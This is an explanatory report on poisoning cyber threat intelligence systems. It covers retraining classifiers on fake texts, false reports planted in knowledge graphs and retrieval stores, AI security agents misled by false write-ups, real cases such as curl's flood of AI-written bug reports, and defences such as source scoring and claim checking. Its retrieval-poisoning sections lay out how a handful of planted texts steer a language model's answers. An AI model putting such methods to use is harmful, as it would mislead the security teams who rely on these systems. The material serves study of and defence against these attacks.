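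There is also some doubt about which network was retrained. *False Alarms, Real Damage* calls it convolutional and cites *Towards end-to-end Cyberthreat Detection from Twitter using Multi-Task Learning* (Dionisio, Alves and colleagues, 2020), whose system both classifies tweets and tags the names in them. Shafee and colleagues (2024), however, called the same cited model a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the words of a text in order from both ends. If the retrained network still did both jobs, the fakes would have needed name tags as well as a label. Leaving the tags blank could have trained the network to find no products or versions in texts formatted like notices. Networks that do two jobs usually share some of their layers, so this could have disrupted the classification too.

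The test probably did not include the fakes. A network trained to accept 9,402 imitation texts should accept nearly all of them, which would produce about 9,000 false alarms instead of 2,373. An accidental swap of the columns for misses and false alarms would not explain the results either. The network would then have labelled almost exactly 11,074 texts positive in each of the last two rounds, and there is no reason for that total to match the number of genuine warnings.

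The misses may also be a real effect of retraining on the fakes. All the imitations came from a chatbot, so the network might have learned to treat the chatbot's style as a sign of security text and relied less on the cues in real tweets. However, the 11,074 real warnings presumably stayed in the training data throughout, correctly labelled, and the fakes' labels did not contradict them. A network that fitted its data as closely as the 2019 networks did would have found nearly all of these warnings again. A network would have missed half of them only if it was too small or stopped training too early.

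Chance alone is unlikely to explain why F1 fell in every round. If the seven rounds were independent and the fakes had no effect, that would happen only once in 5,040 experiments. But if each round continued from the last, one bad training run could have damaged every later result. The published details don't show whether the fakes or a bad run caused the decline.

### The missing controls

A few further runs would narrow down the cause.

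| Control | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Seven rounds with no added texts | Whether repeated retraining damages the network by itself |
| 9,402 more genuine warnings, labelled positive | What a larger positive class does when every label is right |
| 9,402 more ordinary tweets, labelled positive | Whether imitation texts do more harm than careless labelling |
| The same imitation texts, labelled negative | Whether reversed labels would reproduce the published decline |
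| Several runs with different random seeds and batches | How much F1 varies by chance |
| A test on later tweets that the network has never seen | How well the poisoned network handles new warnings |

The run with no added texts would be the most informative. If recall collapsed there too, the fakes would not be the main cause. If recall collapsed in the run with added genuine warnings, wrong labels would not be necessary for the collapse. Shafee and colleagues already had suitable texts for the second control, because their flooding experiment had produced 97,865 paraphrases of genuine warnings that the network accepted. Paraphrases are less varied than new warnings, but "positive" is the correct label for them.

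A slightly different test would be to retrain the network on ordinary tweets randomly mislabelled as positive. In theory, this should raise false alarms and reduce misses. If the network missed more warnings, as it did after training on the imitation texts, its response to wrong labels would differ from the theory in general, not only for imitations.

Repeated runs matter most for the early rounds, where the changes are small. With 11,074 warnings in the test, sampling error in recall is about half a percentage point either way. Differences between training runs can be larger, because the network starts from random values and sees the texts in random order. Shafee and colleagues report repeated runs only for the evasion tests, so it is unclear whether the drop in F1 from 0.935 to 0.920 is more than ordinary variation between runs.

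A held-out test would be easy to arrange because the tweets come from two periods more than a year apart. Researchers could poison a network trained on the tweets from 2016 and 2017 and test it on those from 2018. They would also need to test a clean network, because products and vocabulary change in that time and even an unpoisoned classifier might miss more warnings. The test could include new imitation texts, scored separately from ordinary tweets. The original network already accepted 97% of the imitations, so poisoning could raise that share by only three points, and most of the harm would have to show up elsewhere.

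No one seems to have published a replication. The tweets are public, and in the July 2025 version Shafee and colleagues said they would release their code. Another group could run the control, which has no added texts, without generating any fakes.

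## What changes when a system looks reports up instead of retraining?

In the experiment by Shafee and colleagues, fake texts could not change the classifier until someone retrained it. Other security tools store reports and consult them whenever someone asks a question, so a false report can lead to a wrong answer without any retraining. Some of these tools use a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts that software extracts from reports. Others use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents and answers from them.

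False reports that a relevance classifier correctly accepts are more dangerous in a lookup system, because the system passes on their false claims. An imitation text about sorting drafts by colour would at worst lead to a useless answer.

### One false report about SolarWinds

Ranade and colleagues demonstrated the knowledge-graph attack with a false text about the SolarWinds hack, a months-long breach at a maker of network monitoring software. Security experts had taken over a web domain that the attackers used to control infected computers and turned it into a kill switch for the operation. The false text instead describes the kill switch as a service that a malicious user reaches by clicking an icon.

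The researchers fed this text to a two-stage pipeline. The first stage picks out phrases and sorts them into types. It classified "SolarWinds hack" as a campaign, and "clicks an icon" and "connect the service" as attack patterns. The second stage, a neural network, looks for likely relations between pairs of phrases. It linked the SolarWinds hack to each attack pattern with a "uses" relation, and both relations went into the graph next to facts from genuine reports.

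Ranade and colleagues then queried the graph. When they asked which campaigns had used "clicks an icon", it returned the SolarWinds hack. When they asked for the hack's attack patterns, it returned four, two from genuine reports and two from the fake, with nothing to tell them apart.

The demonstration trained no model, although Ranade and colleagues describe it as poisoning training data. The extraction software stayed the same, and only the stored facts changed. The paper gives a single worked example and does not count how often false reports yield false relations or how many queries those relations would affect. Ranade and colleagues warn that security teams could base detection rules and alerts on such facts, but they did not test this. An analyst might well ignore "clicks an icon", which describes most ordinary computer use.

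Removing the false relations requires knowing which report they came from, which the original pipeline did not record. In *Combating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence using Provenance in Cybersecurity Knowledge Graphs* (2021), Mitra, Piplai and colleagues extended the pipeline to give each report an identifier and link every extracted entity to the report's address, publisher, author and date. A query can then return a fact with its source. The researchers demonstrated this on two reports about spyware but did not measure whether it helps anyone spot a fake.

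The design attaches sources to entities, not to the relations between them. That would be enough to trace "clicks an icon" to the false report if the phrase appeared only there. But if a fake report linked a real hacking group to a real tool the group had never used, both entities would also point to genuine reports, and the source of the false link would be harder to find.

### Why five texts can outweigh millions

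A retrieval system turns a question q into an embedding, compares it with the embeddings of the stored texts, and gives the closest K texts to a language model:

answer = model(q, the K stored texts most similar to q)

A fake therefore competes only with other texts on the same subject. Suppose a store holds a million reports, four of them about the drafts flaw in Fernleaf Mail, and the system retrieves five for each question (K = 5). A false report that version 3.2 still exposes drafts would probably be among the five retrieved for a question about the flaw, and would make up about a fifth of what the model reads. Adding a million reports about other products would not dilute the fake, though it might in a classifier's training set.

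*PoisonedRAG* (2024) measured the effect on general-knowledge questions. With five false texts per question added to a database of 2,681,468 genuine ones, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the targeted questions. Five texts are about 0.0002% of that database, but the system retrieved only five per question, so all the texts given to the model could be false. *Architecture Matters* (2026) describes a later attack that uses only one text per question. It also cites a benchmark of 13 attacks in which systems based on Claude, Anthropic's language model, were markedly more resistant than others.

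These figures apply to each question separately. An attacker has to anticipate what someone will ask, and a text aimed at one question should not affect answers on unrelated subjects.

Some retrieval systems build a knowledge graph from their documents and search the graph. *KEPo* (2026) reports that the success rates of attacks designed for ordinary retrieval fall by up to 80% on these systems. Attacks designed for graphs can still work. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports that altering less than 0.05% of the stored text cut a system's question-answering accuracy from 95% to 50%. That attack broke up the whole graph, so the damage was not limited to one question.

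### Speed and repair

| | Retraining a classifier | Knowledge graph | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes needed | Thousands for a large loss in the published experiment | One, to add a false relation | One to five per question |
| When the effect appears | After analysts approve the fakes and the team retrains | Once the software has processed the report | At the next relevant question after the text enters the store |
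| What it affects | Potentially every text the classifier reads | Queries that involve the false relation | Questions for which the system retrieves the fake |
| How to undo it | Find the fakes, delete them and retrain | Delete the relation, if its source is on record | Delete the text |

A broad loss of accuracy and one wrong answer are different kinds of harm, so the first row does not show that retrieval is more vulnerable overall.

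An example from outside security suggests how quickly a false claim can spread through systems that look up sources. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on a personal website about winning a hot-dog-eating championship that did not exist. ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the claim within about 24 hours, according to a reader comment on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). The comment quotes a chatbot's summary, so the timing is only a rough guide. Despite the post's title, such a short delay suggests that the systems looked the article up, since developers do not normally retrain and release such models overnight.

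Repair is also simpler without retraining. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), repair starts when a user reports a wrong answer. The system retrieves the five closest texts again and uses a language model to check whether each one pushes towards that answer. It sets aside those that do and retrieves replacements, repeating until five texts pass. It then removes the suspect texts from the database. In the main tests, this method classified at least 97.4% of texts correctly and missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones.

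The method depends on someone noticing the error, and it cannot trace attacks that cause random wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues tested it on general questions, not security reports. The language model must judge only whether a text supports the reported answer, not whether the text is true, so the system could delete genuine reports if a user complained about a correct answer.

Fakes that a team fails to find do more harm when the system retrains. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) studied models with hidden triggers when the defender had identified only some of the poisoned examples. Full retraining without the identified examples undid 41% of the poisoning by their measure, because the model learned the trigger again from the remaining ones. Their own repair method undid 94%.

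Even in a retrieval system, deleting a text does not undo what people have already done with it. If a team wrote a detection rule from a false answer, the rule stays in force until someone reviews it.

### Agents that act on what they look up

A wrong answer matters more when software acts on it. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested AI security agents, which are language models that look up technical write-ups and then use tools to investigate and exploit vulnerabilities. Their agent searched 8,651 write-ups. They tested it on 11 practice challenges, which are deliberately vulnerable systems, and 11 real vulnerabilities, using Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

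Each case included one write-up created with a false claim, to check whether the agent's plan would depend on it. In a comparison of three model families with competing sources withheld, the agents adopted the false claim in every test (five of five for Claude and nine of nine each for GPT-5.3 and Gemini).

As a result, the agents dismissed a real vulnerability in four of the nine challenges. In three, they pursued an ineffective or nonexistent route, and in two they identified the right kind of flaw but followed a faulty plan for exploiting it. The dismissals would worry defenders most, since a team that trusted the agent might leave the flaw unpatched.

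A score of 23 out of 23 is not an estimate of how often such attacks succeed in practice. The tests covered only nine different write-ups, and Park and colleagues describe the comparison as a check of selected results. They had also removed the evidence most likely to expose the false claims. Such evidence changed the result in one challenge. All three model families adopted the false claim when the researchers supplied the write-up directly, but an agent that had to retrieve the write-up and work through the challenge with its tools found code that contradicted the claim and rejected it.

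### Three levels of checkable evidence

Park and colleagues explain the pattern by what an agent can use to check a claim. It can use the material in front of it, such as program code, or what the model learned in training. The invented examples below involve a false write-up arguing that the drafts flaw in Fernleaf Mail 3.1 is harmless.

| Level | What could refute the claim | Example of a false claim | Result in the tests |
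|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Code-verifiable | The material at hand | "The code checks who owns a draft before opening it." | Agents almost always rejected it |
| 2. Knowledge-verifiable | The model's own knowledge | "The programming language prevents this kind of access." | It depended on the model |
| 3. Runtime-dependent | Neither of these, only the running system or outside components | "The server software blocks the request." | Agents almost always adopted it |

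A newer model may have more knowledge, which helps at the second level. Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that Opus 4 had adopted, including one about a 2025 vulnerability in the database software Redis, where it cited specific details of how Redis isolates the scripts it runs. At the third level, the model is missing a fact about a particular system, and neither better reasoning nor more general knowledge supplies it.

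The results for the real vulnerabilities fit this account. Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three well-documented ones, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging library. The other eight became public after the model's training data ended, and it adopted the false claims about all of them except the Redis vulnerability.

However, the levels partly describe the results they are meant to explain. Park and colleagues assigned levels to the real vulnerabilities based on the available evidence and whether the models had adopted the claim. The Redis claim, for example, is at level 2 partly because a newer model rejected it. A stronger test would assign the levels first and then predict what an untested model would do. A claim's level also depends on both the claim and what the agent examines, since the outcome of one challenge changed when the agent found the code.

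An agent could also settle some claims at the third level by establishing the exact version of a component or testing how it behaves while running, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. None of their agents tried either check, but the study used only one agent design, so others might already do better.

A simple instruction also helped. When Park and colleagues told the agent to separate claims it could verify from those it could not, adoption fell from 100% to zero or nearly zero in all five challenges they tried. In those cases, the agent could rely on the source code instead. Without such evidence, the instruction can make an agent more cautious but cannot give it the right answer. In an *AuthRank* test where the search returned only poisoned texts, the system gave no answer, which may be the best available result.

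Retrieving several sources also reduced adoption, as long as correct ones existed. But sources can conflict even when none are fake. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) sorted language models' failures on threat-intelligence tasks into 15 types. For general-purpose models, conflicting reports were the most frequent type, at 25%.

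A false write-up is most likely to succeed when the vulnerability is new, because few other sources exist yet. The problem probably extends beyond the few vulnerabilities that appear on Twitter before the official databases list them, since a brief database entry may contain too little information to refute a detailed technical claim.

### A smaller loss in a threat detector

In *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework*, Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta (2025) attacked a system for networks of connected devices such as cameras and sensors. A random forest first classifies the network traffic. ChatGPT-5 Thinking then receives the detected attack's name, the traffic data and a stored description of that kind of attack, and writes an analysis with recommended countermeasures. The researchers replaced the stored descriptions with slightly altered ones and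 compared the model's responses before and after.

Eight language models and the researchers themselves scored the responses out of 10, on two public collections of network traffic.

| Traffic collection | Scored by | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | Language models | 9.85 | 9.23 | 0.62 |
| Edge-IIoTset | Researchers | 9.73 | 8.69 | 1.04 |
| CICIoT2023 | Language models | 9.69 | 8.62 | 1.07 |
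| CICIoT2023 | Researchers | 9.67 | 8.43 | 1.24 |

Ikbarieh and colleagues call the loss "measurable, albeit limited". The random forest was unchanged, so the system detected attacks as well as before and only its advice got worse. In one example, the model still recommended sensible firewall rules against a port scan, in which an attacker probes a device for open services, but left out a tool made specifically to detect such scans.

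The loss may have been small because the model still had the correct name of the attack and the real traffic data alongside the altered description. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, there was often no competing information to offset the false write-ups.

Even the small loss is somewhat uncertain. The researchers scored the effect of their own attack, and the template for the language-model judges always put the pre-attack response first, which could have influenced the scores. A useful control would have replaced the descriptions with harmless paraphrases to show how much scores change when only the wording does. The attack also required permission to overwrite entries in the system's private store, which someone who can only post text online would not have.

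## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Four public cases each show only part of the chain from a fabricated text, through an analyst's approval, to a damaged classifier. Organisations rarely disclose confirmed poisoning of a threat-intelligence platform, according to Shafee and colleagues, who instead cite false stories that spread through such platforms.

That silence is hard to interpret because a team might keep an attack quiet or never notice it. To prove poisoning, a team would need the fake texts, a record of their approval, and test results from before and after the retraining. The attack may also have had few chances to work, since the available surveys suggest that few teams retrain classifiers on their analysts' approvals.

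| Case | Fabricated material | Who accepted it | Damage to a retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal (reported 2020) | Altered ransomware files | Several security products | Alleged but not measured |
| Europcar (January 2024) | A sample of customer records | A public tracker of cyberattacks, for a short time | None known |
| Fake researchers (reported 2021) | Identities and at least one video | Real security researchers | None known |
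| curl (2023 to 2026) | Vulnerability reports, many of them honest mistakes | Nobody, by the project's own account | None, since no model learned from them |

### Altered ransomware on VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file, and security companies collect samples from it. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI failures, describes what researchers at the security company McAfee found when reports of one ransomware family rose unusually fast. Someone had uploaded many samples of it within a short time. The readable text inside the files was equivalent, their code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time (the recorded moment when the program was built). The researchers concluded that the uploader had made the samples by running one original file through a tool that rewrites program code.

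According to AVID, the altered files did not always run. Beek, one of the McAfee researchers, wrote in an earlier account, *added VirusTotal case-study* (2020), that most of them would not run. Several security companies' products still labelled them as that ransomware. Like imitation texts, the broken files had the form of a threat without its working content.

Beek also writes that the files poisoned the data used to train machine-learning models to recognise this ransomware. If so, this is the closest of the four cases to the attack on a threat classifier. But neither account names a retrained model or gives its error rate before and after, and a product can mislabel a new file even if its model was trained long before. The label may not even have been wrong, since a company might reasonably want its product to flag a broken copy of ransomware, though the copy does no harm by itself. Neither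 account identifies the uploader or a motive.

### A breach that did not happen

In January 2024, someone on an underground forum offered to sell the records of nearly 50 million customers of the car rental company Europcar. TechRadar's *Europcar denies data breach affecting 50 million customers* reported that the sample included names, addresses, licence numbers and bank details. HackManac, which keeps a public record of cyberattacks, publicised the claim on X.

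Europcar replied that the data was false. PC Gamer's *No honour among thieves as ChatGPT used to create fake leak* lists the company's reasons: the street addresses did not exist, the ZIP codes did not match the states, and none of the email addresses was in Europcar's database. HackManac then marked the claim as false and removed it. Europcar believed that ChatGPT had probably generated the sample. Klappholz, in *Nearly 50 million Europcar customer records put up for sale*, reported disagreement about AI's role in creating the sample, but this disagreement doesn't affect whether the breach was real.

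Only Europcar could check the sample conclusively, because only Europcar had the customer database, but outsiders could still find faults in it. According to Cyber Daily, Troy Hunt, who runs the breach-notification site Have I Been Pwned, noticed that the email addresses and usernames did not resemble the customers' names. Participants in the laboratory tests of reviewers had far less information with which to judge a text.

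Shafee and colleagues describe such claims as a recurring problem. Scammers advertise invented data or present old leaks as new, and news outlets and threat feeds often repeat the claims before anyone has verified them, so defenders spend time on the wrong problem.

A false breach claim, like other false reports, endangers a system that stores and repeats claims more than it endangers a relevance classifier. The HackManac entry shows that a false claim can get into a public record, and that the record's keeper can remove it once the supposed victim has responded.

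### Researchers who did not exist

*New campaign targeting security researchers* (Weidemann, 2021) described a group that Google attributed to the North Korean government. Its members posed as security researchers on Twitter and other platforms and ran a research blog. Much of the blog analysed vulnerabilities that were already public, and some of the guest posts came from real researchers who did not know whom they were writing for.

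The group invented at least one of its claims. On 14 January 2021 it posted a video that appeared to show a working attack on a recently patched flaw in Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software. Several commenters on YouTube saw that the demonstration was fake. The group then used a second Twitter account to insist that the video was real.

The group wanted access to researchers' computers. It invited some researchers to collaborate and sent them a programming project that contained malware. Others visited the blog and had their computers infected, even though they were running up-to-date versions of Windows 10 and Chrome. The campaign continued after it became public. Google's *Update on campaign targeting security researchers* reported that on 17 March 2021 the same group set up a website for SecuriElite, an invented security company.

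A list of chosen accounts, like the one Dionísio and colleagues used, might not have kept this group out, because its members had made themselves look like people worth following. Nothing in Google's description suggests that they tried to corrupt a threat feed. A classifier trained on their blog would have learned mostly from genuine security text, correctly labelled.

### How invalid reports ended curl's bounty

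The best-documented case concerns curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has about thirty billion installations. In April 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws through HackerOne, a platform for such reports.

By 2 January 2024 the project had received 415 reports. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg counted 64 confirmed vulnerabilities (15%) and 77 reports that mostly described ordinary bugs. The other 66% were neither. Bad reports had not caused much trouble until then, because the team could usually recognise them quickly.

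Language models made false reports take longer to reject. On 28 December 2023, curl received a report claiming a memory error in its WebSocket code. The report was detailed, used good English, and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes and could not find the error. The sender answered questions with more invented details, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon.

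The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities then fell to about 5% in the first half of 2025, when about two reports arrived each week, according to Stenberg (2025) in *Death by a thousand slops*. About 20% were what Stenberg calls "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written reports. The other three-quarters were neither slop nor real vulnerabilities. Stenberg suspected that AI had a part in many of the bad reports but could not tell from the text.

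Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Eight had arrived in the week before Stenberg wrote, so together they could have taken 12 to 96 hours. The security team had seven members, some of whom may have had only three hours a week for curl.

The pace increased again in January 2026. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* newsletter of 16 January reported seven submissions within sixteen hours, which brought the year's total to twenty. Some of the seven described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. The project stopped paying rewards on 31 January, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments.

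curl was not typical. HackerOne gave Stenberg figures showing that reports to comparable open-source programmes that also paid rewards, including those of Ruby and Rails, had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly over the previous year. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the explanation but did not know why curl had attracted more abuse than the others.

The harm resembles flooding much more than poisoning. The maintainers could read the code and test a report's claims, and they rejected the false ones. No classifier was trained on their verdicts. The maintainers lost working time and a good deal of morale.

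### Report quality recovered, but the flood did not stop

| Period | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | 415 in total | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| One AI scan, November 2026 | 45 | 11% |

The number of reports dropped in February, although Stenberg noted on the 12th that some slop was still arriving. The project had ended rewards and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. In March it went back to HackerOne without restoring the rewards and received more reports than before, but this time most of them were good. Stenberg wrote in April that slop was no longer a problem (*High-Quality Chaos*, 2026), and said in October that it had been practically gone since the spring.

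Ending the rewards may have discouraged people who were guessing for money, but it can't explain why curl now receives more genuine reports than it did when it paid for them. Better AI tools are a likelier reason. In an informal poll, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Ruby and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

By mid-November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years. About 43% of the year's reports identified ordinary bugs instead. Counting both, nearly six in ten reports found something to fix, compared with one in three up to the end of 2023.

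The last row of the table comes from a scan that the project had requested from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reviewed the scan's 45 claimed vulnerabilities and found that five were real, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The project had recently raised its bar for calling a minor flaw a vulnerability, so the 11% rate is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

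The remaining claim described correct code as a flaw and proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The maintainers rejected it, but if a project applied suggested fixes without checking them, a false report like this could make its code vulnerable as well as waste time.

Almost every report to curl now involves AI, and most are accurate. Within about a year, machine-written prose stopped being a sign of a bad report. A filter that had learned to reject such prose from the worthless AI-written reports of 2025 would now reject nearly all genuine warnings, even if nobody had attacked it.

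Accurate reports have also worn the team out. By May more than one was arriving each day, and a real vulnerability takes longer to handle than a false one because the team has to write a patch and a public advisory. The project refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, except from customers with support contracts. Since 26 October it has asked people to report minor flaws in public so that outsiders can share the work. Stenberg called the change part of a survival strategy. Shafee and colleagues' variant texts would burden analysts in a similar way.

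The flood has not stopped the team from recognising a serious problem. On 15 September it received a report of one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time, confirmed it within hours, and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

### Most of curl's bad reports were probably not attacks

The North Korean group intended to deceive, and the person selling Europcar's supposed records seems to have intended to as well. It is less clear whether the people who sent curl false reports did. In 2024 Stenberg described "luck seekers" who ran a simple search or a scanner and submitted the results, hoping for a reward. In 2025 Stenberg thought that many senders sincerely believed they were helping, because AI companies' marketing had misled them. In January 2026, after a long conversation with someone whose report Stenberg had publicly mocked, Stenberg wrote that such people are often ordinary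 people who have been misled and might learn from the experience.

The project was harsher in its official policy text, which TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes. It blamed the bounty for giving people too strong an incentive to make up problems "in bad faith". Stenberg also complained of senders who exaggerated small defects and argued for them at length without helping to fix anything. People who act in this kind of bad faith want a reward or credit. Stenberg's explanations of the flood don't include the separate aims of hiding a real attack or corrupting a model.

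The maintainers had to investigate each report before they could reject it, whatever the sender's motive. They often knew only the sender's alias, so a deliberate attempt to exhaust the team could have looked much like reports from twenty unconnected people who each hoped to have one accepted.

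## Which defences keep fakes out of the training data?

Before a stranger's text can change a classifier, a team has to collect it, judge it and add it to the training set. Researchers have published defences for the first two steps, mostly ways to score a text's source or check its claims against other evidence. Nobody seems to have tested any of them on a threat classifier that learns from its analysts' approvals. The argument for protecting the retraining step therefore relies on experiments with other systems and on arithmetic.

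### Scoring the account that posted a text

A team can check who posted a text before reading it closely. Shafee and colleagues suggest considering an account's age, posting behaviour, reputation and likelihood of being a bot, but did not test this. Khurana, Mittal and Joshi (2018), in *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems*, built a score of this kind for security posts on Reddit. Graduate students in cybersecurity labelled 2,000 posts as credible or not, with three students reading each one. The researchers kept the 1,206 posts on which the students agreed well enough, of which 953 were labelled credible.

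Their system combines two models. One turns the security terms in a post into a list of numbers and measures its distance from the average credible post (d₁) and the average non-credible post (d₂):

score = 1 − d₁ / (d₁ + d₂)

For example, one post about an attack on websites built with Joomla was 0.00697 from the credible average and 0.02646 from the other average, so it scored 0.79. The other model uses facts about the post and the account, such as votes, comments, past activity and the reputation of any linked site.

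On an equal mix of credible and non-credible posts, the combined system classified 71.5% correctly. It accepted 69% of the credible posts and 26% of the non-credible ones. In the labelled collection, where 21% of posts were not credible, filtering at those rates would reduce the non-credible share to about 9%, but it would also discard almost a third of the credible posts.

Signs of credibility are also poorly suited to early warning. Khurana and colleagues found that older posts and active accounts tended to be more credible, but the first warning of a threat is new and may come from someone with no history. An established account can also post something false that a reputation score would rate highly. They cite the Associated Press, whose Twitter account an intruder used in 2013 to report explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 briefly fell by nearly 1%, or $136.5 billion.

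Provenance records store where each text came from. When a team discovers one fake, it can use them to find everything else from the same source, but they don't show that a text is true. A team that retrains its classifier would need to record who approved each text and which version of the classifier was trained on it, as well as the source details that Mitra and colleagues' knowledge graph keeps.

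### AuthRank scores reports by what later reports build on

*AuthRank* adapts PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Threat reports seldom cite each other explicitly, so a language model compares pairs of texts on similar topics. If a later text continues the discussion in an earlier one, the system treats this as a citation. The basic score of a document d is

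score(d) = 0.15/n + 0.85 × Σ wⱼ × score(j)

where n is the number of documents, the sum covers every document j that cites d, and wⱼ is the share of j's citation weight that goes to d.

Suppose a store holds a genuine notice about the drafts flaw in Fernleaf Mail, two later reports that cite it, and a false report that nobody has cited. An uncited document scores 0.15/4, or 0.0375. The notice scores 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.0375 + 0.0375), or 0.101. The false report scores much lower than the notice, but the same as the two genuine follow-ups. To help new reports, the full method adds the average score of an author's earlier work and slowly reduces the scores of old documents.

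The system finds the passages most similar to a user's question, taking twice as many as it needs, then keeps the half with the highest scores. On a general set of questions with one to five false documents planted for each, this raised accuracy by about 10 to 15 percentage points in most cases.

The test on threat intelligence was much smaller, with about 300 excerpts and five questions about known hacker groups. For each question, the researchers added ten false passages. The system answered four questions correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which the search had found only false passages. When asked which country Cozy Bear belonged to, it relied on a Wikipedia passage that scored 0.92 and ignored false passages that scored at most 0.31. Although the system gave no wrong answers, five questions are so few that its failure rate could still be up to 45%, at 95% confidence. The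 groups also had years of coverage, which favours a score based on citations.

Another test more closely resembled an early warning. An invented blog vouched for a web domain that an attacker planned to use later. The language model called the domain benign without the score, but answered that it didn't know when given the score. The second answer is better, but the model might well have given it too if a genuine blog by an unknown author had warned about the same domain. *AuthRank* acknowledges that truly new reports from new authors get low scores, and that the experiments did not measure how often this suppresses genuine ones.

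The tests also assume that attackers do not know about the score or adapt to it. The paper names false authorship and artificially built-up authority as possible ways for attackers to adapt, and leaves defences against them to future work. Even without such adaptation, the language model sometimes linked false documents to genuine ones because the false documents also contained true facts.

### Checking the claims in a report

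*An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Janku, Xiao and Caris, 2025) describes VeraCTI, a system that assumes a report is false until there is evidence for it. A language model picks out up to ten key statements and searches the web for articles that support or contradict them. The system also looks up any internet addresses, file fingerprints and vulnerability numbers in public databases. The language model then combines the source's reputation, the supporting articles, the database results and the report's internal consistency into a probability that the report is misleading.

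They tested VeraCTI on 150 reports, 50 of each kind.

| Kind of report | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Fully generated | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Genuine, with altered details | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The recall figures mean that VeraCTI missed two of the generated reports and 11 of the altered ones. Altered reports are harder to catch because most of their content is true and easy to confirm. Shafee and colleagues propose checking each section of a long report separately, which might stop the true parts from hiding the false one, but they did not test this.

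Real use would probably be harder than this test. The genuine reports came from official advisories, security companies and established platforms, sources that other sites often repeat. A warning from a forum would have less support from other sites. Janku and colleagues also don't say whether they excluded the original report from the web search. If they didn't, a genuine report could have counted as evidence for itself.

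*LRCTI* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can search repeatedly for evidence for or against a report. It condenses the report into a short claim, retrieves passages from a collection of security texts, and selects the most relevant sentences. A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then judges whether those sentences support the claim, contradict it or are insufficient to decide. Because such models tend to be overconfident, the system multiplies the model's stated confidence by 0.7. It searches again if the result is below 50%, which means a stated confidence below about 71%. Results improved over the first three rounds of searching and then levelled off.

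On a collection of 1,000 threat reports, the system's average F1 for credible and non-credible reports was 90.9%. It identified 96.5% of the non-credible reports but only 83.3% of the credible ones, so it rejected one credible report in six.

Tang and colleagues also report a micro F1 of 93.6%, which is the same as accuracy when every report gets one label. But they describe a collection in which 547 of the 1,000 reports were credible, and with that mix their error rates give an accuracy of only 89%. Their precision figures suggest that only about 30% of the reports in the test were credible. The labels depended partly on how reliable each report's source was judged to be, so the test may partly measure agreement with those judgements.

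They also gave evidence from their system to eight university students, who had three minutes to judge each claim. The students reached an F1 of 0.815, compared with 0.758 when they used evidence from an older system. Professionals who judged texts without looking anything up did no better than chance in the experiments described earlier. The texts and tasks differ, but the evidence probably helped.

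A more basic limitation of claim checking is that the claims in an imitation text may be true. If Fernleaf Mail can sort drafts by colour, a fact-checker has no reason to reject a text that says so, but the text is still a bad positive example for a relevance classifier. A checker could catch an imitation text that includes an invented vulnerability number, but somebody has to check whether the others describe a threat at all.

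### Genuine early warnings fail the same checks

The genuine reports that VeraCTI rejected often described emerging threats that other sources had not yet documented, or contained unusual technical details. VeraCTI was also more likely to reject reports with few addresses or file fingerprints to look up.

Even threats that are no longer new often lack a second source. Vasan and colleagues note that attackers reuse an attack against many targets, but each victim sees only its own case. They cite a measurement in which 67% of security vendors analysed threats and only 17% shared the results. Sharing can expose the victim, and 17 of the 18 practitioners they surveyed named protecting sensitive information as a challenge. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites an overlap of 2.5% to 4% between the threat data of different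 vendors. At that overlap, a team that accepted an item only when one particular other vendor also listed it would reject roughly 96% of genuine items.

Official databases can be slow too. A checker that relied only on the US National Vulnerability Database would have marked the 2017 tweet about the Red Hat flaw as unsupported for well over a year.

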